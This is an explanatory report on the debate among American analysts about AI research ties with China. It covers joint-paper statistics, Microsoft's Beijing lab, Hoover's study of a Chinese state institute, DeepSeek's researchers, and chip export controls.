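# How US think-tank analysts divide over AI research ties with China

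## The analysts, their institutions and the ties they argue about

American analysts of Chinese technology disagree about whether AI researchers in the United States should keep working with researchers in China. Some think the United States gains a lot from the contact, and that ending it would deny China little because so many of the results are online. Others think joint work gives a rival skills it could not learn by reading, and sometimes gives them to the rival's military.

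The ties are much older than the argument. In 1979, when Washington and Beijing opened diplomatic relations, the first agreement their leaders signed covered science and technology, according to Scott Kennedy's *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (2024), a volume of essays by scholars from both countries. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in the late 1990s and hardly anyone in Washington minded, because hardly anyone thought of China as a technological power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, puts the turn in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan. As he told the newsletter ChinaTalk, in Welch and Schneider's *AI’s Regulatory Future* (2023), American officials noticed a strong competitor and a thick web of research ties at about the same moment, concluded that the ties had produced the competitor, and wanted to cut them. (That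 is Sheehan's sketch of people he disagrees with, and they might draw it differently.)

US policy on research ties with China hardened. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. In its early years prosecutors mainly pursued academics who had not properly disclosed Chinese ties on grant applications, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The Biden administration later renegotiated and narrowed the old science agreement with China.

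### The people and their employers

Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and co-director of its US–China AI Initiative. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a news correspondent, and much of his work now traces how Chinese officials arrive at their rules for AI. Jeffrey Ding is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, not a think-tank employee. He publishes translated Chinese writing about AI in ChinAI, a weekly newsletter with more than 12,000 subscribers. He argues in his book that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it first. Most people who follow the debate would put both men on the side of engagement.

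Gregory Allen, whom they would put on the other side, is a senior adviser at the AI centre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington. He is best known for his work on chip controls. Before CSIS he spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he took part in official talks on AI with the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army. He therefore has more direct experience of talking to the Chinese military than one would expect from his label. Paul Scharre is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons and later wrote *Four Battlegrounds*, a book about AI and national power.

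Three more analysts have done work for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. Glenn Tiffert, a Hoover research fellow, is a historian of modern China. Jeffrey Stoff, a former government analyst, founded the Center for Research Security and Integrity. He and Tiffert have written for Hoover about the Chinese partners of American laboratories. Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Hoover, studies American intelligence agencies and has also studied where researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained.

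Carnegie and CSIS take no institutional positions on policy. Allen and Kennedy both work at CSIS, and each presents his work as separate from the institution's views. Allen opened his Senate testimony of late 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, by saying that the views in it were his own, and Kennedy's volume opens with a similar notice. A headline such as "CSIS wants tighter chip controls" is a mistake because it attributes an analyst's views to the institution.

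Kennedy's project to rebuild scholarly ties with China began in 2022, during the pandemic, when he and Wang Jisi of Peking University each spent several weeks meeting scholars and policy people in the other's country. In July 2023, a dozen American scholars met privately with 17 Chinese scholars in Beijing, and 18 Americans and 12 Chinese met at CSIS's headquarters that October. Sheehan went to both meetings and wrote one of the 27 chapters that came out of them. The Henry Luce Foundation funded the project, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation gave Peking University money for the Chinese participants. The participants did not try to reach a common position, and Kennedy and his co-author Yu Tiejun report as much disagreement within each national group as between the two.

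Someone could join Kennedy's project and also argue for Allen's chip controls without contradicting himself. Most of the project's chapters concern exchange in general, or fields such as economics, history and climate. Only three, including Sheehan's, are about AI, and they cover how to govern the technology rather than how to build it.

### How AI knowledge crosses the border

Joint papers, which have authors at both American and Chinese institutions, get most of the attention. American companies also create ties through their labs in China, which hire local researchers who work with colleagues at headquarters and sometimes leave for Chinese firms. Researchers also meet at conferences, which matter more in computer science than in most fields because computer scientists publish their work there.

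The movement of students and researchers is another tie between the two countries. In Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. They found 41 percent working in China and 34 percent in the United States. The 2022 figures were 27 and 46 percent, though that earlier edition, from a now-closed think tank where Sheehan once led research on Chinese technology, used a much smaller sample. Of the researchers who took their first degree in China, 69 percent now work there, up from 57 percent. Those who move between the two countries still go overwhelmingly to the United States, by about 30 to 1. Both camps therefore have difficulty describing the movement of students and staff as simply a leak or a gain. The United States gains when a Peking University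 graduate joins an American company, but she may later return to China with what she has learned.

Some knowledge passes between the United States and China without any contact between researchers. Researchers post papers on public servers before peer review, often with their code. Some companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the right hardware can run the models and build on them. Chinese companies do this too, so American researchers can learn from their models.

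Sheehan's case relies heavily on open publication. He told ChinaTalk that machine learning is easy to replicate. Once a paper is online, researchers anywhere with basic coding skills, data and computing power can reproduce the result and extend it. If Americans stopped writing papers with Chinese colleagues, those colleagues would still read new American papers as soon as they were published.

This argument is strong for published results, but it does not cover know-how, the practical knowledge that people gain by working together and that never gets into the paper. It also weakens as companies publish less. Jordan Schneider raised that point while interviewing Sheehan and predicted that companies would put profit ahead of openness. Hadrien Pouget, then Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, explained that companies had put up with openness because publishing built their reputation and attracted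 talent when they could not sell much of the work, but that ChatGPT had shown they now could.

Chips provide computing power, one of Sheehan's conditions, but they are a separate matter from published research. Anyone can copy a published method any number of times, and nobody can recall it. Advanced chips are physical goods that few firms can make. Each sells for roughly $25,000 to $60,000 by Allen's figures, and the largest AI cluster of March 2025 held more than 200,000 of them. A government can require a licence for such goods and stop shipments at the border. Smugglers may get some chips through, but they have to physically move each one.

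Rules on chipmaking machines can also cut off know-how, because the companies that sell the machines teach customers to use them. Allen testified that before October 2022 this could include helping Chinese firms plan, install and troubleshoot production lines for advanced chips. But the rules don't affect a computer vision paper written jointly by professors in California and Beijing.

### How much joint work there is

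The United States and China are each other's largest partner in AI research. In March 2023 Sheehan said that their joint work outnumbered that of the next pair of countries "almost by a factor of five". The figure is best treated as rough, because he gave it in conversation and prefaced it with "I think". He referred listeners to ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, a public database at Georgetown University, for the detail. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) measured growth instead, reporting that joint papers had quintupled since 2010, to 9,660 a year. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) used the Georgetown data to put the total over a decade at more than 46,000.

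The United States and China are still the biggest pair of collaborators at the most selective venues. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading conferences, where US–China work made up about 12.4 percent of all international collaboration in 2020–2024. The share varies by subject, from about 15 percent in web search and information retrieval to about 8 percent in machine learning, the subfield that supplies methods to much of the rest. The researchers suspect that bad relations between the governments explain the low share in machine learning, but they have no direct test of this.

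Whether the tie is growing or shrinking depends on whether one counts joint papers or takes them as a share of output, and, for shares, on which country's output is used. The number of joint AI papers was still rising in 2021, but slowly. ETO found an increase of about 3 percent on the year before, at a time when Japanese government analysts found a 5 percent fall across all research. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), a study of nearly half a million papers up to 2021, finds that a growing share of American papers involve China, while China's rate of working with the United States has slipped since 2017.

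Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 papers and write 100 of them together, so joint work is 10 percent of each country's output. Some years later they write 150 together, but the first country now publishes 1,200 papers and the second 2,000. The joint share has risen to 12.5 percent in the first country and fallen to 7.5 percent in the second, even though the two now write more papers together.

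So a falling Chinese share is weak evidence that American policy has reduced collaboration. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes this point with data from 2018 to 2022. Over that period, the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell in all 20 subject areas with usable data, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If security rules were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in engineering than in psychology.

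China's growth does not explain everything, though. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the number of joint US-Chinese papers each year with the number expected from how much each country collaborates overall. They estimated the expected number by generating random versions of each year's co-authorship network, in which every country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers. From 2000 to 2021, the number of US-Chinese papers rose but fell further and further short of the expected number. The shortfall began to grow in the 2000s, well before the China Initiative or the chip controls, so those policies may have sped it up but cannot have started it.

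The evidence for later years is thinner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million papers published up to 2025. They place the peak of collaboration in 2017–2021 and call the period since then one of "strategic bifurcation". ASPI, which studied 74 technologies rather than only AI, dates the peak to 2019. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, and slightly more than a quarter do now. ASPI attributes the decline to the new security policies, mainly because the timing fits, which is weak evidence given what happened in psychology.

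All these figures count papers, which are a poor measure of what the analysts disagree about because they show where the authors work but not what anybody learned. When a Microsoft researcher in Beijing writes a paper with a colleague in Seattle, the database counts it as a joint paper, although the knowledge may never have left the company before publication. When a Chinese student spends five years in an American lab, publishes only with the Americans there and then goes home, the database records no joint paper, although he may have taken a great deal of know-how with him. The totals also count a paper on crop disease the same as one on tracking a person from camera to camera. And they leave out companies that have stopped publishing, however much their staff talk to people abroad.

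### Engagement, restriction and decoupling

Positions in the debate range from engagement through restriction to decoupling. Engagement means keeping research ties with China open by default, with limits on particular partners or projects. Restriction means limiting particular partners, goods or subjects while leaving other ties in place. Decoupling means ending all research and technology ties.

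Engagement and restriction overlap, since supporters of either will allow some ties and forbid others. They differ mostly in where they start. A dean practises engagement if she lets her staff work with any Chinese university unless she finds a specific reason against it, as she does with the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities whose main mission is to support defence research. A government practises restriction when it picks out a class of chip, or a whole research subject, and closes it to China. Decoupling would stop a historian's archive visit as well as a chip buyer's order.

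Writers also use "decoupling" to describe something already happening rather than something they want. ASPI uses it that way, and the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, describes a "progressive, though not yet comprehensive, decoupling" of scientific work. One can accept that description and still regret the decoupling. ASPI's article ends with a call for "recoupling on new terms", and Kennedy closes his volume with a case for "calibrated" recoupling.

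An analyst can also stand at different points on the scale for different issues. In his testimony, Allen firmly supports restrictions on chips and the machines that make them, but this does not mean he would stop a joint paper on machine translation. Sheehan's defence of joint papers likewise does not commit him to selling China the chips.

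## Joint labs and joint papers: Microsoft's Beijing lab and a Chinese state institute

### Microsoft Research Asia and ResNet

Both camps use Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998, as an example. Sheehan, then at the think tank MacroPolo, studied the lab in *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019). He took one famous paper from the lab, followed its four authors and tried to work out who had gained.

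The paper, which researchers call ResNet, came out in 2015. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and a deeper stack can pick out more complicated patterns. Past a certain depth, though, extra layers used to make networks harder to train and their results worse. The ResNet team added shortcuts that carry the signal around a few layers and add it to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction to their input. This allowed networks to grow much deeper. The team won two of the most important image-recognition contests of 2015, and by 2017 DeepMind was using the technique in AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. ResNet had 25,256 citations between 2014 and July 2019, the most of any paper in any field.

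All four authors earned their degrees at Chinese universities, and as far as Sheehan could tell, none had lived or worked outside China before the paper appeared. Kaiming He, the lead author, did his doctorate in Hong Kong. By 2019 all four had left Microsoft. Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI lab in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company that the US government put on the Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, where China has interned Uyghurs on a huge scale. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving-car company in Beijing.

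Microsoft gained less than one might expect, because the team put the paper online as soon as the method had won the main contest, and competitors adopted it almost at once. Sheehan thinks Microsoft benefited more from the lab's improved reputation, which helped it recruit the next set of graduates. The lead author went to Facebook, and two experienced researchers went to Megvii. Their work there benefited the Chinese security agencies that buy Megvii's products.

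Sheehan then considers what would have happened if Washington had forced Microsoft to close the lab in 2012. Kaiming He and Sun had been working together for three years by then. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet there, and then Sun might never have joined Megvii. They might instead have gone to Baidu, which opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and would probably have let them publish. Or they might have ended up in a government or military lab that kept the method to itself. Sheehan does not claim to know which outcome was most likely. He is much more confident that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the lab in 1998.

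One paper is weak evidence for a policy, and Sheehan chose this one because it was the most cited of all. An ordinary paper from the same lab would have helped American companies far less, while the researchers who wrote it would have been just as free to leave for Megvii.

*Microsoft Aided an Adversary’s AI Ambitions*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, condemns Microsoft's role in the same history. It charges that Microsoft wanted market access and talent, and in return trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance state. It adds that several of DeepSeek's top engineers had worked at the lab.

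The history is largely undisputed. Sheehan himself calls the lab perhaps the most important single institution in the growth of Chinese AI, and his list of its alumni includes Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president. But an engineer's time at the lab is weak evidence that she could not have learned the same things elsewhere. The charge is strongest for the early years, which no one can change now, because China then had few other places to learn them.

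### The Institute of Automation

The Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation (CASIA) is a state institute with about a thousand staff. It does respected work in AI and neuroscience, and it also develops technology for the police. In *Eyes Wide Open*, a Hoover report, Stoff and Tiffert (2021) set out to document the police work and identify the institute's American collaborators.

Stoff and Tiffert collected more than 1,200 publication records from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 493 came from a Chinese database and showed CASIA's collaborators within China. The other 744 were English-language articles with at least one author at CASIA and one at an American institution. Stoff and Tiffert also read the institute's Chinese and English websites and researched its spin-off companies.

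The websites and companies were more revealing than the papers. In 2013 CASIA set up a video investigation laboratory with two police forensic centres and a surveillance firm it partly owns. In 2019 one of its teams won a police-ministry award for a handheld terminal that identifies people by iris, face or fingerprint. A spin-off called Watrix sells police a system that the company says can recognise people by their walk from 50 metres away, even if their faces are covered. Another spin-off, Vistek, advertised the use of its products in Xinjiang. Stoff and Tiffert also found partnerships with the People's Liberation Army, all of the Seven Sons, five state defence conglomerates and a division of the nuclear weapons complex. Much of this information appeared only in Chinese.

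The publication records give weaker support. Stoff and Tiffert class 19 of the 493 Chinese records as clearly supporting police or surveillance research. Some plainly do, such as a survey of ways to estimate which direction a person's head is facing, written with a police university. But the 19 also include a paper on spotting birds' nests on railway power lines and two on aligning lung scans, included because a co-author worked for a company spun off from a police institute. Of the 744 articles written with Americans, 48 (about 6 percent) concern surveillance or biometrics, while 289 deal with medicine or neuroscience and credit funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Stoff and Tiffert suspect that the English-language record understates the surveillance share, since CASIA does most of its work in Chinese.

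They acknowledge that they made no technical assessment, so they cannot say how mature the research was or whether the police or the army could use it. They also say they read only a sample of the surveillance articles closely, and concede that none of those articles would seem suspicious to a reader who did not know the background. There is strong evidence that CASIA serves the police, but almost none on whether American co-authors improved its police technology.

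Stoff and Tiffert reply that nobody can separate CASIA's good work from the bad. Some of the same scientists hold posts in both the brain-research centre and the surveillance laboratory, and the state can demand research and data from any employee. They therefore asked the Commerce Department to put CASIA on the Entity List and refuse export licences by default, and asked federal agencies to withhold funding from researchers who work with institutes like it. They accept that these measures might impede some science that benefits everyone.

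An earlier Hoover report, *Global Engagement* (2020), examined more than 250 papers that Americans wrote with the Seven Sons, and argued that a partnership can be risky even if it is legal. Stoff later told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that Americans had written more than 27,000 articles over five years with Chinese military, defence-industry and surveillance bodies, and called that a low estimate (*The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). Although the count is a good measure of how little American universities vet their partners, it is a poor measure of what China's army has learned from them, because it covers all of science and includes work with military medical institutions as well as weapons factories.

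Tiffert draws a milder conclusion than the numbers might lead readers to expect. In PolicyEd's *China & the US* (2024), a short Hoover video, he says that Americans would want to work with Chinese researchers on their merits. He objects to the hundreds of collaborations with people tied to China's defence base, on subjects such as hypersonics and jet engines. He recommends full-time specialists to assess partners and better data on those partners, rather than broad restrictions on working with China. Sheehan would probably agree with most of this.

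### Published results and know-how

ResNet supports Sheehan's argument that Chinese researchers can read published results anyway. But the argument leaves out the value of the researchers themselves. Megvii could download the paper for free, and it still hired two of the people who wrote it.

The argument's other weakness is that companies are publishing less. Welch and Schneider quote an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, complained about "freeloaders", including nation states, that read the field's research without adding to it. Sheehan said the field was divided over how much to share. He recalled that when OpenAI gave only selected users access to its model GPT-3, Facebook said it would build something bigger and give it away. Pouget, his Carnegie colleague, expected open projects to struggle more as the gap between private and public knowledge widened.

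If the leading companies publish less, Chinese researchers can read less of their work. But this secrecy adds little to the case against joint papers, because a company that hides its methods is not going to publish them with a university in Beijing. It matters more for staff who change employers and for American companies' own labs in China, since people can take unpublished methods with them.

Apart from the risk of leaks, Stoff and Tiffert think Americans should consider what they are helping to build when they refine tools for tracking people alongside an institute that supplies the Chinese police. Sheehan's point about the internet does not rebut this objection, because although everyone could read the finished paper, it might not exist without its American authors.

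Sheehan's position in 2023 was more restrictive than that argument suggests. *Can Democracies Cooperate with China on AI Research?*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer (2023), called business as usual with China "unsustainable". According to Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023), the three wanted researchers to check whether a joint project would give the Chinese side something it could not get by reading the final paper, such as engineering know-how or a private dataset. If it would, the researchers should look at the partner's military and security ties and at how someone might misuse the work. At a minimum, universities should review their partnerships with the Seven Sons. The three also suggested that universities consider screening out "high risk" students, including those who belong to the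 Chinese Communist Party, which has nearly 100 million members.

They wanted guidelines rather than a law, and they would keep international conferences open to everyone except clearly bad actors such as spies. Brookings' summary of the paper describes a risk-based rebalancing that often will not require complete disengagement. They also did not call for American companies to close their labs in China. Closing them could once have slowed China significantly, they wrote, but that time had probably passed, and knowledge now often flows from the Chinese labs back to the American parent and the rest of the field. ResNet is one example, though it does not show how common this is.

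The Brookings and Hoover analysts disagree more about the Chinese state than about joint papers. Sheehan and his co-authors argue that the party lacks the expertise, resources and desire to direct the details of every institution's work. Stoff and Tiffert stress that it can demand anything from anyone. Both can be right, since a state may have a power it seldom uses. The question hardly matters for CASIA, because the institute advertises its police work, but it matters a great deal for an ordinary university department, where an American partner knows only that the party could make demands.

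The United States also cannot impose any of these limits alone, because Chinese researchers can work with Europeans if American universities pull back. The Brookings analysts therefore wanted allies to adopt similar limits. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at Aachen, told Science|Business that Europe would do better to spend more on its own research than to limit the exchange of ideas.

### Choosing which ties to keep

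Three months later, Scharre of CNAS, whom most people would place on the side of restriction, published an essay that reads in places like a case for engagement, *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (2023). He wrote that "pure decoupling is a weak strategy". He would end work with the Chinese military and human-rights abusers but keep the ties from which the United States gains more than China does. He names two: Chinese students who come to America and stay, and Chinese companies' dependence on chips made with American technology. He also warned that the chip controls of October 2022 could speed up China's drive to make its own chips. His point about students has weakened since, because a growing share of Chinese-trained researchers now work in China.

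The Quincy Institute, which favors restraint, is more relaxed than Scharre about most of science. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) propose sorting research fields into green, yellow and red by the kind of harm, its likelihood and its severity. A field is green if all three are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or the worst outcome would be catastrophic. Astronomy and most chemistry are green. Red work would stay inside the United States.

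Wagner and Simon provisionally put AI in red, but they expect panels of experts to move parts of the field, such as theoretical machine learning and language processing, to yellow or green. They are less settled on computer vision, which their discussion notes mark as yellow but their table lists with military AI as "high-consequence". They compiled the table with help from the AI model Claude and present the scheme as a working hypothesis, so it would be unfair to read too much into one cell. Still, until the panels meet, their default for a joint AI paper is stricter than the one Sheehan and his co-authors proposed.

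### A paper on how people walk

Suppose a computer-vision group at an American university wants to write a paper with a state institute in Beijing on recognising people by their gait. Doctors could use the method to monitor Parkinson's disease, and police could use it to follow someone whose face is covered.

Under Hoover's test, the university first examines the partner. It reads the institute's Chinese website, checks who funds its papers and looks up its spin-off companies. One of these companies sells gait recognition to police departments, so the university turns the project down, regardless of what the paper would contain.

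Under the Brookings test, the university looks first at the project. If both groups use public video and post all their code with the paper, the institute gets little it couldn't download later, apart from whatever its staff pick up on the weekly calls. The project probably passes. But suppose the Americans also bring unpublished footage of 3,000 hospital patients, and a student from Beijing spends six months in their lab learning how to clean it. The institute would then get private data and know-how, so the university would have to take the police business into account and should refuse.

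The tests therefore give different results for the version with public video. Refusing it would keep very little from the Chinese police, who can read the paper, but it would stop the Americans from helping to improve a police tool. A university that objects to giving such help has a good reason to refuse.

If the Americans instead shared their private footage with a rehabilitation hospital that had no police or military ties, the hospital would pass Hoover's check. Stoff and Tiffert would still want an ethics board to review the work, as they do for any gait-recognition research with partners in authoritarian countries. The Brookings test would still flag the footage, but the group could solve most of the problem by not sharing it.

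### The rules in late 2026

Since 1985, official US policy has been to keep basic research as open as possible and to classify whatever the government needs to control. Congress and the agencies have now added limits on unclassified work, which mostly depend on who the partner is.

The Pentagon acted first. The defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do basic research with institutions on the "Section 1286 list", the department's list of foreign institutions of concern, according to AAU, an association of leading research universities. The next year's act extended the limits. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon then ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. On 19 October 2026 the Pentagon announced the end of more than 80 collaborations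 with Chinese organisations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the collaborations dangerous. The figure does not show how many of them involved AI or what any of them had passed on.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, is also moving to restrict such collaborations, which it used to weigh case by case. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported in July that the NSF would move to a ban covering listed institutions and their employees. Ohio State University told its researchers that the ban draws on 12 government lists and that the NSF intends to start it in fiscal 2027, which began in October. According to the University of Rochester, senior researchers on a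 grant may not hold a post at a listed institution or accept its funding while the grant lasts, and must certify when they apply that they meet these conditions.

The NSF had not specified what counts as collaboration when Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) wrote its advice. RPI's *General Research Security Requirements* tells staff to assume that co-authoring a paper from NSF-funded work counts, and lists Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, two of the Seven Sons, as examples of restricted partners. Moolenaar wants the same rule for every federal agency, and a Senate bill would bar federal research funding for any collaboration with a listed entity or anyone associated with one.

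These rules are close to what Stoff and Tiffert asked for in 2021. They leave little room to apply the Brookings test, since a harmless project loses its funding if its partner is listed, while a risky one can go ahead if its partner is not. The NSF's ban applies only to its grants, so it does not cover a company that pays for its own lab in Beijing.

China has begun to set its own limits. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. If gait recognition were listed, the Beijing institute could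 keep sharing its published papers with American colleagues but would have to register before sending them an unpublished method.

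## DeepSeek: three explanations of a Chinese company's success

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2023. His fund, High-Flyer, trades by algorithm, and by mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week DeepSeek had the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology companies, as Turkel recalls in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, a Hudson Institute report.

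Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's report that training V3, the model underneath R1, had cost about $5.6 million, when people thought such models needed hundreds of millions. The company had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure covered only the final run and left out earlier experiments. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen judged the January models about as good as the best American ones of the previous summer, and thought the press coverage out of proportion to the technical achievement. But he was surprised, he wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report, that the advances came from a Chinese lab whose staff seemed to have trained almost entirely in China.

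### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked that impression. They searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found past or present employers and universities for 201 of them. Of those, 111 (55 percent) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, but 31 of them had stayed just a year. Nine had stayed five years or more, and only three of those were still there.

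In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, adding two newer papers and bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had never left China. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in America were no more likely to stay there. The number with American experience rose to 80, or about 30 percent of the 271, compared with a quarter the year before.

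These figures are imprecise, partly because OpenAlex can merge two people who share a name. The American employers listed for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Amgen and a children's hospital in Boston, and some of these jobs probably belong to namesakes. A merged profile tends to add a foreign job that the real author never had, so the share who never left China may be higher than the studies report, and some of the long-stay returnees may not be DeepSeek's people. The author lists also include people who aren't researchers. About a quarter of those credited on V3 were data annotators or business and compliance staff.

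A bigger gap for the argument about research ties is that Zegart and Johnston sort institutions by country, so they presumably count a year at Microsoft's Beijing lab as a year in China. The Hoover numbers are therefore compatible with the Foundation for American Innovation's charge that several of DeepSeek's top engineers had worked at that lab.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, approached the question by studying researchers based in the United States. They returned to a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which Sheehan had helped assemble for an earlier study. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

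This seems to contradict Hoover's 70 percent because the two studies picked their people differently. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten is Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then went home and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. A study of Moonshot's authors would count Yang as a returnee but miss almost all of the 87 who stayed, because people who settle in America rarely write papers for a Chinese company. DeepSeek's author list has the same bias, so it is very poor evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, though it is good evidence of where DeepSeek's staff came from.

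Zegart and Johnston write of DeepSeek's researchers that "those who are trained here are not retained". This is roughly true of the company, but they sometimes use it to draw conclusions about American retention in general, which a sample of one Chinese firm cannot support.

The Carnegie sample includes only people who were already in America in 2019, so it misses students who chose Tsinghua over Stanford in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledge signs that fewer are arriving, which fits the Hoover finding that China now trains strong researchers who never go abroad. The sample is also small, and another hundred people could easily have given a result of 80 or 92. A count of ten returnees also doesn't measure what they took with them. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

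The two pairs nearly agree on policy. Zegart and Johnston want the United States to compete much harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and to teach science and mathematics better in its schools. They warn that export controls and spending on computing cannot solve the problem alone. Sheehan and Zhuang ask for research grants, more certainty about visas and investment in high schools. Zegart and Johnston call it a one-way transfer of knowledge when Chinese students go home with what they learned. They do not conclude that the United States should admit fewer of them, although the Hoover numbers could be used to make that argument.

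### Allen's case for chip controls

Allen attributes DeepSeek's success mainly to its computing power. According to a summary of his work in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls aimed to cut China off from the best AI chips, the design tools and machines needed to make them, and the foreign parts needed to build those machines.

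Allen thinks the export controls have worked, though they were badly run. In his 2025 Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he called it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He makes a similar argument about chipmaking machines. In April 2018 SMIC, China's most advanced processor maker, reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. Export controls blocked the sale, and SMIC has been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation of chips.

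DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips. The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by reducing that speed and leaving processing power largely unchanged, and it sold them to China legally until Washington closed the gap in October 2023. Allen finds DeepSeek's claim believable because many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks suit chips with slow connections, though he does not rule out that it also had smuggled chips. On this account, a good team built V3 with chips the controls had failed to stop, so V3 is little evidence of what that team could have done without those chips.

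Others argued that the controls backfired because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Allen replies that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency and that DeepSeek's gains followed the existing trend. He adds that the critics never ask how much further China would have got with all the chips it wanted. And because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, each one sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one.

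Allen's best evidence is Liang's statement in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Liang was the person the controls had supposedly helped, and he said this months before R1 started the argument. Allen's account of a China without controls is plausible but necessarily guesswork, and his point about American customers holds only while chips are scarce. He also relies heavily on unnamed officials and industry sources, especially about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

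The more serious charge is that controls push China to make its own chips. Allen replies that China pursues self-reliance with or without them. The United States put no export controls on solar cells or electric cars, and Tesla trained a whole network of Chinese suppliers, but China still came to dominate solar cells and compete fiercely in electric cars. He asks senators to imagine Washington offering China unlimited nuclear submarines. China, he argues, would buy them, copy them and keep paying for its own programme, so the sales would not preserve America's lead.

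The submarines show that China would want its own industry under any American policy, but critics of the controls can accept that and still argue that controls speed up the effort. Allen concedes part of this, since fear of controls was enough to make the memory-chip maker YMTC start replacing its American suppliers. He reports that the campaign began in 2019, before any significant controls applied to the company, and had more than 800 people working on it full time. But he insists that a stronger desire for self-reliance does not guarantee faster progress, which also depends on how hard the technology is. That is fair for lithography machines, but less so for software. By his own account, Huawei's chips suffer from poor software, and DeepSeek has the skill to help improve it. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to do that work.

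In November 2026, Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* cited Chinese experts who made the same charge, saying that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and would be expected to choose experts with this view, but Scharre of CNAS gave a similar warning in 2023.

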